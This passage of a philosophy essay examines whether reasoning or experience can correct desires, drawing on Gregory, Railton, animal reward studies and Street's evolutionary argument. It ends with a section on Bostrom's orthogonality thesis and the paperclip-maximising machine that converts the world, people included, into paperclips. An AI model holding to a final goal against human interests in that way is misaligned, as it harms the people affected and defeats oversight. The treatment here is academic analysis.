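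Gregory also discusses Amy, a heroin addict who believes she has very little reason to take the drug but craves it strongly. She may have only a weak desire for heroin that moves her far more than it should, or she may be moved by a more primitive compulsion rather than a desire. Gregory favours an explanation that combines both with a genuine desire to avoid withdrawal.

On this theory, Sally's desire to smoke should change exactly as her beliefs about reasons do. If she learns only about the risks, she can still believe that a cigarette would be pleasant and that this is some reason to have one. She will then rightly still want to smoke, but she will want even more to stop. If she learns that smoking would give her no pleasure, she should lose the desire. If she is still drawn to smoking after that, the cause must be a feeling, a compulsion, or an irrational belief she hasn't given up.

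So reasoning can correct Sally's desire, but partly because Gregory doesn't count the states that reasoning leaves untouched as desires. The distinction between hunger and wanting to eat does have independent support. But it is harder to believe that a compulsion explains Sally's behaviour if her craving leads her to walk through the rain to the one shop she thinks is open, because the craving then combines with her beliefs about means just as a desire would. Calling the craving something other than a desire doesn't answer a Humean who doubts that reasoning can stop someone from being drawn to cigarettes.

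Gregory handles obsessive wishes differently. T. M. Scanlon describes being unable to stop reading advertisements for new computers, although he judges that he has no reason to buy one. Gregory thinks Scanlon does see some reason, such as the new machine's speed, and would take one if it were free and no trouble. On this account, the desire is weak but keeps coming to mind. Similarly, Gregory wants to avoid torturing people far more than he wants bacon sandwiches, but he thinks about the sandwiches much more often. Gregory's account seems right about the computer, but Sally's craving does more than occupy her thoughts, because she ends up smoking.

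### How evidence could change an appearance

The appearance view can perhaps explain the traveller after all. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that evidence changes desires indirectly. Nobody can want coffee for its taste without some idea of what coffee tastes like. A desire therefore depends on beliefs, perceptions or imaginings about what its object is like, and new evidence can change these. For example, a woman wants a coffee and imagines its usual flavour. Then she remembers that she has just brushed her teeth, and imagines coffee mixed with mint. That doesn't seem good to her, so she no longer wants the coffee. She doesn't have to conclude that it would be bad and then infer that she should stop wanting it.

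Perception can work in a similar way. One species of eucalyptus has round leaves when young and long, tear-shaped leaves when mature. In McCormack's example, a visitor to a forest sees two kinds of tree until her friend explains this. Afterwards she sees the round-leaved trees as young versions of the others. This is a better example than Gregory's snakes, because the explanation changes what she sees only if she understands it. If her friend had told her there were two species, the trees would have gone on looking like two species.

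McCormack also explains why cravings persist. On this account, desires come from a capacity to pick out value by feeling, which works independently of people's beliefs about value. It may respond too readily to certain values, especially pleasure, and it can also respond to something that merely resembles a good thing. Habits of imagination can sustain a craving too. Someone who always thinks of coffee in terms of its taste and the lift it gives her may go on wanting another cup even though she believes it will make her feel sick.

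This describes Sally better than Gregory's theory does. At eleven o'clock she imagines smoking as she has thousands of times before, and the doctor's figures play no part in it. If she could imagine being out of breath on the stairs just as vividly, the cigarette might lose some of its appeal. Reasoning corrects her judgement straight away, but it corrects her craving only if it changes how she imagines smoking, and it may fail even then.

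McCormack thinks that Gregory overestimates how closely desires follow evidence. People would wonder what was wrong with Sally if she accepted the doctor's figures but still believed that smoking was safe, yet nobody is surprised that she still wants a cigarette. If desires were beliefs, these different expectations would be mistaken. Gregory can answer that beliefs about reasons are more prone to irrationality than other beliefs, especially when they are connected with motivation. McCormack replies that Gregory would then need a separate account of how motivation comes under rational control, which his theory was supposed to explain.

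McCormack answers the argument about cyclic preferences less convincingly, by saying that desires can be irrational because they fail to cohere with the rest of a person's mind or would lead her to incoherent beliefs. But the steps of Escher's staircase don't cohere either, and nobody is irrational for seeing them as they look. The philosopher who can't decide how to get to her conference still seems to have made a mistake that a viewer of the drawing hasn't.

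McCormack's examples also concern what the desired thing would be like, and an argument about its value may not change how a person imagines it. The man who wanted his dead rival's reputation to sink concluded that there would be nothing good in it. He learned nothing about the rival or about reputations, so he still imagines the same disgrace, and McCormack's account gives no reason to expect his desire to fade. According to Gregory, the desire should disappear along with his belief that the disgrace would be good.

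Some final desires seem to disappear in this way. A woman who grew up thinking that insults to her family call for revenge may be argued out of the idea and lose all interest in retaliating. This supports Gregory's view but doesn't prove it, because she may also have begun to think about the people she would have hurt.

### The force of a desire

Karl Schafer's version of the appearance view suggests a different answer to Gregory's point about actions. McCormack reports that Schafer agrees with Tenenbaum that value belongs to the attitude of desiring, not to its content. On this view, the content of Sally's craving is only that she smokes, and the craving presents this as good.

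Gregory assumed that an appearance makes it rational to believe whatever the appearance represents. But if Sally's craving for a cigarette represents only that she smokes, the corresponding belief would be that she is smoking, and the craving obviously doesn't make that belief rational. It is more natural to say that the craving supports an *intention* to smoke, since the intention has the same content and, like the craving, is practical. Desires would then make actions rational without first making it rational to believe anything about value.

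The experience of wanting something seems closely connected to that thing's seeming good. In *What is the attitude of desire?*, McCormack argues that defenders of the attitude view must either deny this connection, which is implausible, or explain it by adding unfamiliar kinds of mental state. McCormack prefers to say that a desire represents its object as good and presents this as true. But a state that presents something as true seems best suited to supporting a belief, so Gregory's objection applies again.

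Schafer's version doesn't obviously make desires easier to correct. Sally could learn through reasoning that her craving presents something worthless as good, but she might still have it. If she then refused to form the intention it supports, reasoning would have corrected her action but not her desire.

### Reasons instead of goodness

Milona and Schroeder (2019), in *Desiring Under the Proper Guise*, agree with the appearance view that desires involve something like perception, but they think people perceive reasons rather than goodness. They begin by asking how a mental state comes to represent one thing rather than another. If the experience people normally have when they look at squares represented triangles, healthy people would be wrong almost every time they had it, which is a good reason to think it doesn't represent triangles.

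Perception is sometimes systematically wrong, as with the Müller-Lyer lines. But one common explanation of this error is that people judge size partly by apparent distance, which gives the right answer in ordinary surroundings. Milona and Schroeder therefore propose an Accuracy Constraint. A claim about what a perception represents is plausible only if either such perceptions are accurate in people whose minds work normally, or we can explain the inaccurate ones as we explain illusions.

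They test the guise of the good with the example of a race. Shelly and her rivals are about to run an Olympic 400-metre final, and each wants to win. If each woman's desire presents her own victory as good for the world, most of these desires must be wrong, because it makes no real difference to the world who wins. The desires don't seem to be illusions either, since they respond to thoughts of glory and endorsements, which have little to do with how good the world is.

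Perhaps each desire instead presents its object as good for the person who has the desire. That account fits the runners, but not Kunal, who wants a friend of a friend to get a promotion that won't benefit Kunal at all. Using this account for selfish desires and the other for the rest doesn't help with two women in a hungry village who each want their own family to get the food. Neither woman wants only her own good, and it makes no difference to the world which family eats.

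Milona and Schroeder conclude that a person who wants something sees herself as having reasons to do what she believes will help to bring it about. Each runner in a race sees a reason to train hard and eat well, and all of them can be right, because reasons count in favour of actions and different people can have reasons for conflicting actions. They find the same pattern in morality. Most people think it wrong to kill one innocent person even to prevent two other killings. This is puzzling if what matters is the number of killings, but not if everyone has a reason not to kill.

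The Accuracy Constraint is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that all desires present things as good but that nothing is good, because every desire would then be inaccurate. It is also a problem for Hazlett's proposal that partiality is an illusion, since he would need to say when the same process gets things right. It is less of a problem for Oddie's later view. If ways of being have value, as he suggests, then all the runners may be right that winning is a good thing to do.

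On this theory, Sally's craving makes it appear that she has a reason to go to the shop. If she learns that the shop is closed, the appearance goes away because it depends on her beliefs about means, as Hume would have expected. If she learns about the risks of smoking, she has stronger reasons to stay at home, but she may still be right that she has some reason to go. The appearance would prove inaccurate only if she discovered that she would get nothing out of smoking, and even then it might persist.

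It then matters where reasons come from. In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, McCormack (2022) counts Schroeder among the philosophers who think that people's desires give them their reasons. If that is right, wanting something for its own sake guarantees at least some reason to pursue it. The desire would supply the very reason it presents, so nobody could be wrong in this way about what she ultimately wants. The claim that desires present reasons therefore makes desires open to correction only if some reasons don't depend on desires.

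McCormack rejects desire-based theories because some basic desires seem to give no reason to act. McCormack holds instead that a felt desire is either an awareness of value or an illusion of it. For example, a passenger whose legs ache on a long flight wants to stretch them, and in wanting this she knows immediately that relief is a reason to stretch. If Sally's craving for a cigarette is an illusion of value, she is entitled to ignore it altogether. But the two kinds of desire can feel alike, so she may have to think about her history with smoking to find out which kind she has.

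### Desires without any guise

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reject all these views in *Desires without Guises*, a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection. They argue that wanting something need not involve any evaluation of it. In their example, a man at the start of a long meeting remembers a joke that would be inappropriate, offensive to some of his colleagues and not even slightly funny. He sees nothing good about telling it, but he could still want to, even if the desire is too weak to make him do it.

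Most of their cases are less dramatic. Thomas plans to take a break from reading and wants to go to the kitchen to make coffee. He believes that going to the kitchen is a way to get coffee, but he has never considered whether going there would be *good*. Pauline, a devoted filmgoer, badly wants to see a new French film that has divided the critics. She has no idea whether it is a masterpiece or a waste of an evening, and she will regret going if it is bad. She therefore suspends judgement about whether seeing it would be good, though she still wants to.

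Thomas and Pauline are a problem for anyone who identifies desires with beliefs about goodness. Gregory can reply that Thomas believes he has a reason to go to the kitchen, because the coffee is there, and that Pauline takes the chance of a masterpiece as some reason to see the film. A defender of the appearance view can say that the film attracts Pauline although she hasn't made up her mind about it. Döring and Eker think that if the film seems any way to her, it seems neither good nor bad, which is hard to reconcile with how much she wants to see it.

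Döring and Eker's strongest objection to the appearance view concerns desires that people have without feeling them. A woman who wants to finish her novel still wants to while she is asleep, when nothing seems good to her. A defender could say that she is disposed to find the prospect attractive when she thinks about it. Döring and Eker answer that a person can have both the disposition and the desire all afternoon without the prospect once seeming attractive to her. McCormack's account of awareness and illusion covers only felt desires. That limit is reasonable for a theory of cravings, but according to Döring and Eker, desires that people aren't feeling at the time explain most of what they do.

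The objection is a weaker argument that such desires can't be mistaken. If the novelist's plan would seem good to her whenever she thought of it, and it isn't good, she is disposed to get something wrong. A defender could call her desire inaccurate in this derivative sense, but would then have to admit that not every desire is itself an appearance.

Döring and Eker also doubt that evaluations help us make sense of actions, as Quinn thought they did. If the man who turns on radios believes that turning them on is good in itself, they find his behaviour no less bizarre, and his belief also needs explaining. They think we make sense of an action when we see what goal the person was pursuing and how she thought the action would achieve it, whether or not she valued the goal. Boswell replied to such examples that an action must seem good in some particular way, and Döring and Eker's radio man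 still sees no particular way in which turning on radios is good.

If they are right, Sally's craving may just be an inclination to do what will get her a cigarette. It doesn't represent smoking as good or as something she has reason to do, so no discovery about smoking could show it to be inaccurate. Reasoning has corrected her mistaken belief that smoking is worth the risk. It may also correct what she does, for example if she asks a friend to keep her cigarettes.

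Reasoning could still end Sally's desire in another way. Döring and Eker agree with Velleman that people can wish for, but not desire, what they think is unattainable. If Sally wanted a particular brand of cigarette and became convinced that no packets were left and nobody could ever make it again, her desire would turn into a wish. She would have learned that she can't have the cigarette, but this has no bearing on whether it would have been worth having.

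## Whether experience can change a desire: learning, reward and evolution

When Sally finds the corner shop locked, this corrects her belief that it is open, but not her desire for a cigarette. If anything can correct her desire in the same way, it must be something she could find out about cigarettes, most obviously what it is like to smoke one.

Peter Railton has turned this idea into a theory of how desires change through learning. On his view, someone who gets what she wants also finds out whether it was as good as she expected, and this changes how much she wants it afterwards.

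### Expectation and disappointment

In his address *That Obscure Object, Desire* (2012), Railton seems to agree with Quinn that the man who turns on radios has no desire to turn them on. According to *Railton, Peter – That Obscure Object, Desire* (2013), an online summary of the address, he thinks a desire combines a feeling of attraction to something with a striving for it.

Railton explains how the two parts work together in his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection. To want something is to feel favourably toward it, to some degree. The feeling makes the person expect it to be satisfying or beneficial, and moves her to pursue it. If experience turns out better than expected, the feeling grows stronger, and if it turns out worse, the feeling weakens. For example, an advertisement may make an expensive watch seem to promise confidence and status, but the buyer may find that it brings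 neither.

Railton's main example is a young lawyer who wants to become a partner in a leading firm and gradually loses the desire as she learns what that life is like. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she expects the life to be worth 8 on a scale of 10, but each year in the firm feels like a 4. If each year moves her expectation halfway to 4, it falls to 6, then 5, then 4.5, and her desire weakens with it.

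Railton thinks beliefs work in much the same way. Someone who believes that his watch keeps good time relies on it, and he relies on it less after it has kept bad time in a hot climate. Neither belief nor desire is under his direct control.

A Humean can say instead that the lawyer always wanted a satisfying life and believed that a partnership would give her one. Once experience corrected the belief, her instrumental desire for the partnership disappeared, like the longing for the fruit in Hume's example.

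Railton replies to the Humeans by quoting Hume, who complained of a quality in human nature that "makes us desire objects more according to their situation than their intrinsic value". Hume thought people could be fully convinced that a distant good was better and still choose a nearer one. In such cases their beliefs are correct, so the fault must lie in the strength of their feelings. Hume also held that people come to undervalue good things they are used to. Railton suggests that sympathy with those who will suffer from a choice can help correct such errors.

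These passages show that a person's feelings can be out of proportion even when her beliefs are in order, but not that experience can correct a final desire. Someone who prefers a small pleasure today to a larger one next week may want pleasure for its own sake in both cases, and Hume's remarks don't suggest that she is wrong to want it.

*Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a blog post on an earlier paper by Railton, raises a similar doubt about someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because he expects a new and pleasant taste. He seems to really want the taste, so his desire for the fruit is purely instrumental.

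That may be right about the fruit, but a person doesn't always want a thing for what she expects to get from it. A woman who wants to see an old friend may expect to enjoy the evening, yet she wouldn't be content to enjoy a stranger's company just as much. If the evening is dreary and she becomes less keen to see him, experience has weakened a desire for something other than enjoyment. It is less clear that experience has corrected the desire, because one dull evening may show little about whether the friendship is worth having.

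### Satisfied desires and satisfied people

A person can get exactly what she wanted and then regret it. In *How to Keep Up Good Appearances*, Uku Tooming says that in such cases the desire is satisfied but the person isn't. Tooming suggests that if a person's satisfaction is one kind of goodness, we can explain what went wrong by saying that her desire misrepresented its object as good.

This requires desires to be sensitive to whether getting their objects would satisfy the person, and Tooming's theory explains how they could be. People can't perceive what doesn't exist yet, so he proposes that a desire involves imagining its object as good. Someone who wants ice cream imagines eating it, and it seems pleasant. She doesn't decide how pleasant it seems, because that depends on what she is disposed to like. Similarly, a hunter who wonders whether he can jump a stream can't find out by choosing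 to imagine himself on the far bank.

Tooming used to imagine that a hamburger in a neighbourhood pub would be delicious. He knew that he reacted badly to greasy, bland food and accepted that the burger probably wouldn't please him, but it still seemed good until he had tried other foods in the neighbourhood and his tastes had changed.

This is awkward for a Humean who thinks Tooming wanted the burger only as a means to pleasure. An instrumental desire should have disappeared when he concluded that the burger wouldn't be pleasant, but his desire stayed. Still, it isn't obvious that experience *corrected* it. He already had good evidence about the burger, and it was his tastes that changed. If different meals had given him a stronger taste for grease, the same process would presumably have made the burger seem even better.

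### Rats and salt

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that some of a rat's motives change only after the right experience. In their work on incentive learning, well-fed rats learned to press a lever for a food. The experimenters then made the rats hungry and let them press the lever again, but withheld the food so that the rats couldn't learn anything new about it during the test. Hunger made the rats work harder at the lever only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. The others seemed not to know how good the food would be to a hungry animal.

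The result fits Railton's theory well, because a rat has to try the food while hungry before the food's greater appeal affects how hard the rat works. By trying it, the rat learns how rewarding the food is in that state. The experiment does not distinguish learning that food is good from learning that one enjoys it.

Some motives change without any such experience. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) put a metal lever into a rat's cage, played a sound, and then delivered salt solution into the rat's mouth through a tube. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. They learned to turn away when the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signalled sugar, which they liked, and a third signalled nothing.

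After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that produced a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the levers appeared without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats ran to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as they always had and still ignored the third.

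The rats stopped avoiding the lever before they had tasted the salt again, which they should not have done if only experience of an outcome could change its appeal, as in the example of the lawyer. Robinson and Berridge conclude that a rat's brain combines what it has learned about a cue with the body's present state each time the cue appears. They also examined the brains of other rats for Fos, a protein that indicates recent activity in neurons. Fos increased most, by about 1,700 per cent, in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, when rats with a salt appetite saw the lever. The appetite alone produced a smaller response.

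When the rats tasted the solution again, they made the tongue movements that indicate pleasure 40 times as often as on any previous day. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were less attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the test.

These changes also happen with things other than salt. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how warmth feels better to someone who is cold and water tastes better to someone who is thirsty.

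The rats hadn't been wrong about salt before their appetite changed, because an animal with enough sodium has good reason to avoid very salty water. An animal that is short of sodium has good reason to drink some. If the rats' appetite was responding to anything valuable, it kept up with a change in what was good for them. Similarly, a person who stops believing that it is raining when the rain stops is keeping up with the weather, not correcting a mistake.

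It also responded imperfectly. The rats gnawed the metal lever, even though it contained no salt. The injections worked by imitating the brain's usual signals of sodium deficiency, so a rat that received those signals when it had plenty of sodium would presumably want salt just as much.

The two sets of experiments don't divide neatly into actions that require experience and attractions that don't. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that rats also work harder for salt when they first become deficient, before they have tasted it in that state. In other cases a single experience has a large effect. *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014) reports that 24 hours of drinking salt solution changed rats' later appetite for salt, while a day of dehydration or of salty food did not.

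### Wanting what one no longer likes

Railton's theory works only if disappointment reduces motivation, and in addiction it often doesn't. Railton notes that people can crave a drug intensely even when taking it no longer gives them any euphoria. On his account, the feeling of attraction in such cases has stopped regulating the striving. If this has happened to Sally, each cigarette disappoints her, but she wants the next one as badly as before.

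Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, distinguish liking a reward, wanting it and learning what predicts it, and find that these can occur separately. By "wanting" they mean the pull that a reward or its cues exert on behaviour, which isn't quite the ordinary meaning of desire. In an earlier review, *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded from animal studies, including their own new study of dopamine-depleted animals, that dopamine contributes to this pull but not to the pleasure of a reward or to learning about that pleasure. Addictive drugs appear to act directly on the system behind wanting, so taking a drug can make it more attractive even when it gives little pleasure.

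The separation makes Railton's account of Sally more plausible, since it shows how a desire could fail to learn. But it also creates a problem for defenders of the appearance view, who have to say whether the pull toward the cigarette is a desire. If it is, a desire can apparently grow without anything seeming better, and the claim that desires are appearances of the good looks false. If only liking counts as desire, a desire is an appearance of the good, but it isn't what makes Sally go out in the rain. Railton avoids this choice by treating desire as a compound, so he can say that Sally's desire has broken down.

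Desire-as-belief faces a different difficulty from Timothy Schroeder's argument, reported by Lauria and Deonna (2017) in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, that the brain structures responsible for motivation are distinct from those involved in perception, memory and belief. This makes it less likely that changing someone's beliefs about reasons automatically changes what moves her. It doesn't refute Gregory, because a single mental state could depend on several parts of the brain.

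However, not all wanting is a drive to remove a lack. Railton cites an experiment in which researchers kept dogs' stomachs full through a feeding tube, yet the dogs still wanted to eat when they saw food. He infers that they had a favourable view of eating itself, which experience could in principle revise.

### Pleasure and value

Suppose a man wants to inspire fear for its own sake. He gets power over other people, terrifies them, and enjoys it more than he had hoped. On Railton's theory, the experience should strengthen his desire. If inspiring fear is worthless, this process has made him worse at recognising what is good, even though every part of it worked properly.

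This is the main objection to treating satisfaction as evidence of value. Railton partly anticipates it. He says that a change in desire counts as learning when it both comes from responding to relevant evidence and produces an attitude that corresponds to a genuine value. The change in the man's desire is therefore not learning. But this condition doesn't explain how anyone could tell from experience whether it has been met. The man who comes to love terror and the woman who comes to love her garden both find that things went better than they expected.

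Railton thinks that moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning systems. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that even if he is right, philosophers who rely on their intuitions still have to give reasons for trusting them. Anyone who relies on feelings of satisfaction has to do the same, because a system can be very good at learning without learning about value. A chess program, for example, can become very good at winning without learning whether chess is worth playing.

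Railton doesn't think desire aims at the good in any simple sense. Things can seem exciting, engaging or enticing, and he doubts that these are all ways of seeming good. He also says there may be no desires that reason requires of everyone, only better and worse ways of responding to what happens when people act on the desires they have. Two people who responded perfectly could therefore end up wanting different things if they started from different feelings.

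Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, instead connects desire with reasons through the biological function of basic desires. These are desires that simply come over people, such as wanting something sweet, and Sally's craving is a plausible example. Shaw thinks they have a function in the same sense as a heart or a tongue, because they exist today as a result of moving earlier creatures to eat, drink, flee and mate. He assumes that people have prudential reasons to do such things, and concludes that the function of basic desires is to attune people to some of their reasons.

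In Shaw's example, someone passing through a market notices plump, red strawberries. Her attention goes to their colour, and she feels an impulse to treat it as a reason to eat them. She doesn't have to think about reasons, so the theory can also apply to a small child who wants ice cream.

Having a function also makes error possible. A heart fails at its function when it stops pumping, and a desire might fail too, perhaps because a modern supermarket is so unlike the places where a taste for sugar developed. In another of Shaw's examples, Tom sees a chocolate cake and wants a slice. A scientist then alters Tom so that chocolate will cause him pain and no pleasure, and tells him so. Tom believes her but still feels drawn to the cake. A few painful bites might well remove the desire, even though her testimony didn't.

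Shaw's theory depends on the assumption that fulfilling these functions is good for people. This is reasonable for eating and drinking when one needs to, but less so for everything that helped earlier creatures reproduce, which may have included jealousy and a readiness to attack strangers. Shaw limits his claim to a subset of prudential reasons, so he needn't defend such desires in general. But we then need a way to tell which desires are attuned to reasons, and their function doesn't provide one.

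### Street's argument

Sharon Street turned this worry into an argument against realism about value in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Her target is people's evaluative attitudes in general, including the unreflective tendency to feel that something calls for a certain response. It therefore applies to desires if they are appearances of the good. The argument has five steps:

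1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that avoided injury and cared for their young left more descendants than creatures that didn't.
2. If some things are good independently of what anyone wants or believes, then either selection pushed people's attitudes toward the truth about these things or it didn't.
3. If it didn't, it would be a remarkable coincidence if their attitudes were mostly accurate. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course.
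4. If it did, the realist has to explain how. The natural explanation is that recognising what was good helped people's ancestors to survive. Street thinks there is a better scientific explanation, on which caring for children spread because it led people to look after their children, whether or not this was good.
5. So realists can't explain why people's attitudes would be accurate, and it is more plausible that value depends on those attitudes.

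The fourth step shows a difference between desire and ordinary perception. Seeing predators helped our ancestors because the predators were really there, and someone who saw predators that weren't there would have wasted a lot of time. An explanation of why parents love their children refers to children who survived and had children themselves, but it doesn't seem to need the further claim that their survival was good.

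Street also asks what people would value if they had evolved differently. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males. If people had evolved more like lions, men might have felt that such killings were called for, and been as confident of this as parents now are that they should protect children. Perhaps those men would have been wrong, but a realist has to explain why the attitudes people actually have are more likely to be right.

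The argument also applies to desires that change through learning. Railton's lawyer judged her career by her feelings of boredom, pride and loneliness. Natural selection didn't prepare anyone for a career in a law firm, but it helped shape those feelings. If they have no connection with value, neither does a desire revised in response to them.

### Realist replies

People have used careful thought to criticise their preference for relatives and their hostility to outsiders, although both may once have been useful. This might suggest that reflection can correct attitudes shaped by evolution. Street replies that people can criticise one evaluative attitude only by relying on others, which natural selection also influenced. Reflection may still achieve something, but her reply prevents a realist from treating it as a completely independent check.

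David Enoch suggests that survival, or whatever selection favours, is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people toward valuing things that promote survival, and these things tend to be good. On this view, the match between people's attitudes and what is good isn't a coincidence, even though their ancestors didn't have to detect goodness. Knut Skarsaune makes a similar proposal about pleasure, which he thinks is usually good. Creatures evolved to pursue what gave them pleasure, so they often pursued something good.

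Critics object that Enoch and Skarsaune assume a claim about value when the reliability of such claims is in question. This objection isn't decisive, since nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on some of the senses. But eyesight can fail a test, as when someone sees a step that isn't there and falls. A realist who assumes that survival is good would expect people to value it, so the fact that they do can't count against her assumption.

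The realist can also resist the fourth step by appealing to Oddie's claim that values have effects. If a child's flourishing is one way for something to be good, its goodness can help to explain why parents evolved to care about it. But this doesn't show that flourishing *is* good, and someone who thought that only the survival of genes was good could give a parallel explanation.

A realist who thinks that desires are evidence of what is good can also question whether an evolutionary explanation cancels that evidence. Suppose a mother wants her son to recover from a painful illness, and his recovery seems good to her. Learning that mothers evolved to care about their children isn't obviously like learning that a demon has made something seem good, as in Oddie's radio case. To undermine her evidence, a critic would have to show that her son's recovery would have seemed good to her even if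 it had not been good.

The critic can't simply hold the boy and his illness fixed and imagine that his recovery isn't good, because it is hard to say what that would mean. Most realists think that two situations that are alike in every other way must be equally good. So if his recovery is good, it is good in every possible situation that is otherwise exactly like this one.

I think it would be a mistake for a realist to stop there.

 

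The example of the lions raises the same doubt without changing the facts about value. The child's recovery is still good, but we imagine different observers, to whom killing another male's offspring seems right. If they would be as confident as the mother is, her confidence alone can't show that she is the one who sees correctly.

Desires can therefore still be evidence of what is good, but weaker evidence. An evolutionary explanation may discredit some desires much more than others. If selection explains why people crave sugar long after they have had enough, and there is no other reason to eat more, the craving is poor evidence that more sugar would be good. The desire for a sick child to recover has other support, including the child's own desire to recover and the awfulness of being in pain. Street would answer that this support also comes from evaluative attitudes, so anyone who finds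 it convincing already trusts some of those attitudes.

### What a channel from value to desire would need

For experience of value to correct a desire, the desire would have to change because of what its object is worth, even when the object's worth and its pleasantness differ. In the case of the man who enjoys inspiring fear, something about his experience would have to weaken his desire even though he likes what he got.

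His victims' distress is the most likely candidate, because it may begin to spoil his enjoyment if he sympathises with them. A Humean will say that the man has discovered something he dislikes. Johnston, who thinks feelings can reveal value, could say that the man has become aware of something bad that was there all along. Both descriptions fit what happens, so the realist needs an independent reason to think that sympathy is more accurate than the pleasure it interrupts.

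If the man feels no sympathy, he will learn nothing from the same scene, however often he sees it. His victims suffer just as much, but their suffering does not affect what he wants. Experience could then make two people's desires converge only if both were capable of the relevant feelings.

Experience would also have to be able to correct desires for things a person can't live through. Railton admits that he has argued mainly from cases in which experience bears directly on what someone wants. He thinks people can also learn about more abstract desires if they can detect, even indirectly, a difference between what they imagined and what happens. A woman who wants her name to stay on the town hall for centuries might see a forgotten benefactor's name on another building and feel nothing. Her reaction is some evidence about her own plan, but its usefulness depends heavily on her drawing the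 right lesson from it.

Experience can correct a desire only if the person's feelings respond to value and affect what she pursues. Addiction can damage the connection between feeling and pursuit while leaving the feelings intact, so Sally may find every cigarette disappointing and still keep buying them.

Finally, people would need some way to discover that the feelings themselves were misleading. Just as someone can check a suspect thermometer against another one, a person can compare how something seems to her when she is tired, when she is rested, and after she has heard from the people it affects. These comparisons can reveal a passing mood or a private bias, but not an error that everyone shares, which is the kind Street's argument gives us reason to worry about.

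A realist who holds that pleasure is good, whatever anyone thinks of it, can meet most of these demands fairly easily. On her view, the hungry rats that tasted their food learned about something good. But each rat tasted only its own food, and a person likewise feels only her own pleasure. To learn by experience that her neighbour's pleasure is just as good, she would have to be moved by a pleasure she doesn't feel.

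## The orthogonality thesis and the guise of the good, 2012 to 2026

An artificial agent might be unmoved by anyone's pleasure or pain. In Nick Bostrom's best-known example, a machine's only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It understands physics, economics and human beings far better than people do, and uses this understanding to turn the world, including people, into paperclips. If any final desire is mistaken, this one surely is, so we might expect a machine this intelligent to notice the mistake.

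In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any final goal "could in principle" be almost as intelligent or as stupid as you like. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. One agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another only about calculating digits of pi. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

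Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the usual way unless they will occur on a Tuesday. This man would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational, and Bostrom takes no stand on that. The preference need not impair the man's intelligence in Bostrom's sense, since he might still predict exactly how much an operation on Tuesday will hurt and plan his week around it flawlessly.

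The thesis depends heavily on this definition of intelligence. Someone who counted a sense of what is worth wanting as part of intelligence could reject the thesis at once, but she would be rejecting a different claim from Bostrom's. It remains an open question whether an agent that became good enough at predicting and planning would start to want different things as a result.

### If Hume is wrong

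The Humean theory of motivation suggests that a machine would not give up its goals just because it became more intelligent. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, cite Hume when they say that an advanced machine will use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than conclude that they are pointless. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, describes the objection that some true beliefs may necessarily motivate anyone who has them, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would acquire those beliefs. If Hume is right, this objection fails because no belief can motivate by itself.

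Bostrom says his thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate, he thinks it could be true in any of three ways:

1. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do.
2. An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
3. A system might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

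An overriding desire for paperclips makes sense on the appearance view. Paperclips would seem overwhelmingly good to the machine, and might still seem so after it had concluded that they were worthless, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. The machine would then keep making paperclips if it acted on the appearance rather than on its judgement. People can act on either, but the appearance view doesn't imply that every agent can resist acting on appearances.

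Desire-as-belief leaves less room for desires that override beliefs about reasons. If Gregory is right that wanting to do something is believing that one has a reason to do it, a very strong desire to make paperclips is a belief that there is a very strong reason to make them. The desire can't override the machine's beliefs about its reasons, because it is one of them. If the machine concluded that it had no reason to make paperclips, it would no longer want to make any. Gregory could allow that the machine might still make them, but only from a compulsion that wasn't a desire.

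The suggestion that an intelligent machine might lack the right beliefs is harder to answer, as Danaher, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 9*, also thinks. To predict what people will do, the machine has to know what they think is good, but not whether they are right. On desire-as-belief, however, the machine can't lack beliefs about reasons altogether, since it wants paperclips. It would have to keep a false belief about its reasons while correcting its errors about everything else. A defender of desire-as-belief can fairly ask why an intelligent machine wouldn't correct this kind of mistake too.

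Although Oddie is a realist, his version of the appearance view gives Bostrom some support. If knowledge of value depends on desires, as Oddie thinks, a machine to which only paperclips have ever seemed good has no evidence that anything else is good. Greater intelligence would help it reason from its evidence but wouldn't supply better evidence.

The guise of the good doesn't apply to a system with nothing like beliefs or desires. Danaher has trouble imagining such a system, especially since it is unclear what would count as being like a desire, but guesses that one is possible.

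### Why a machine would keep its goal

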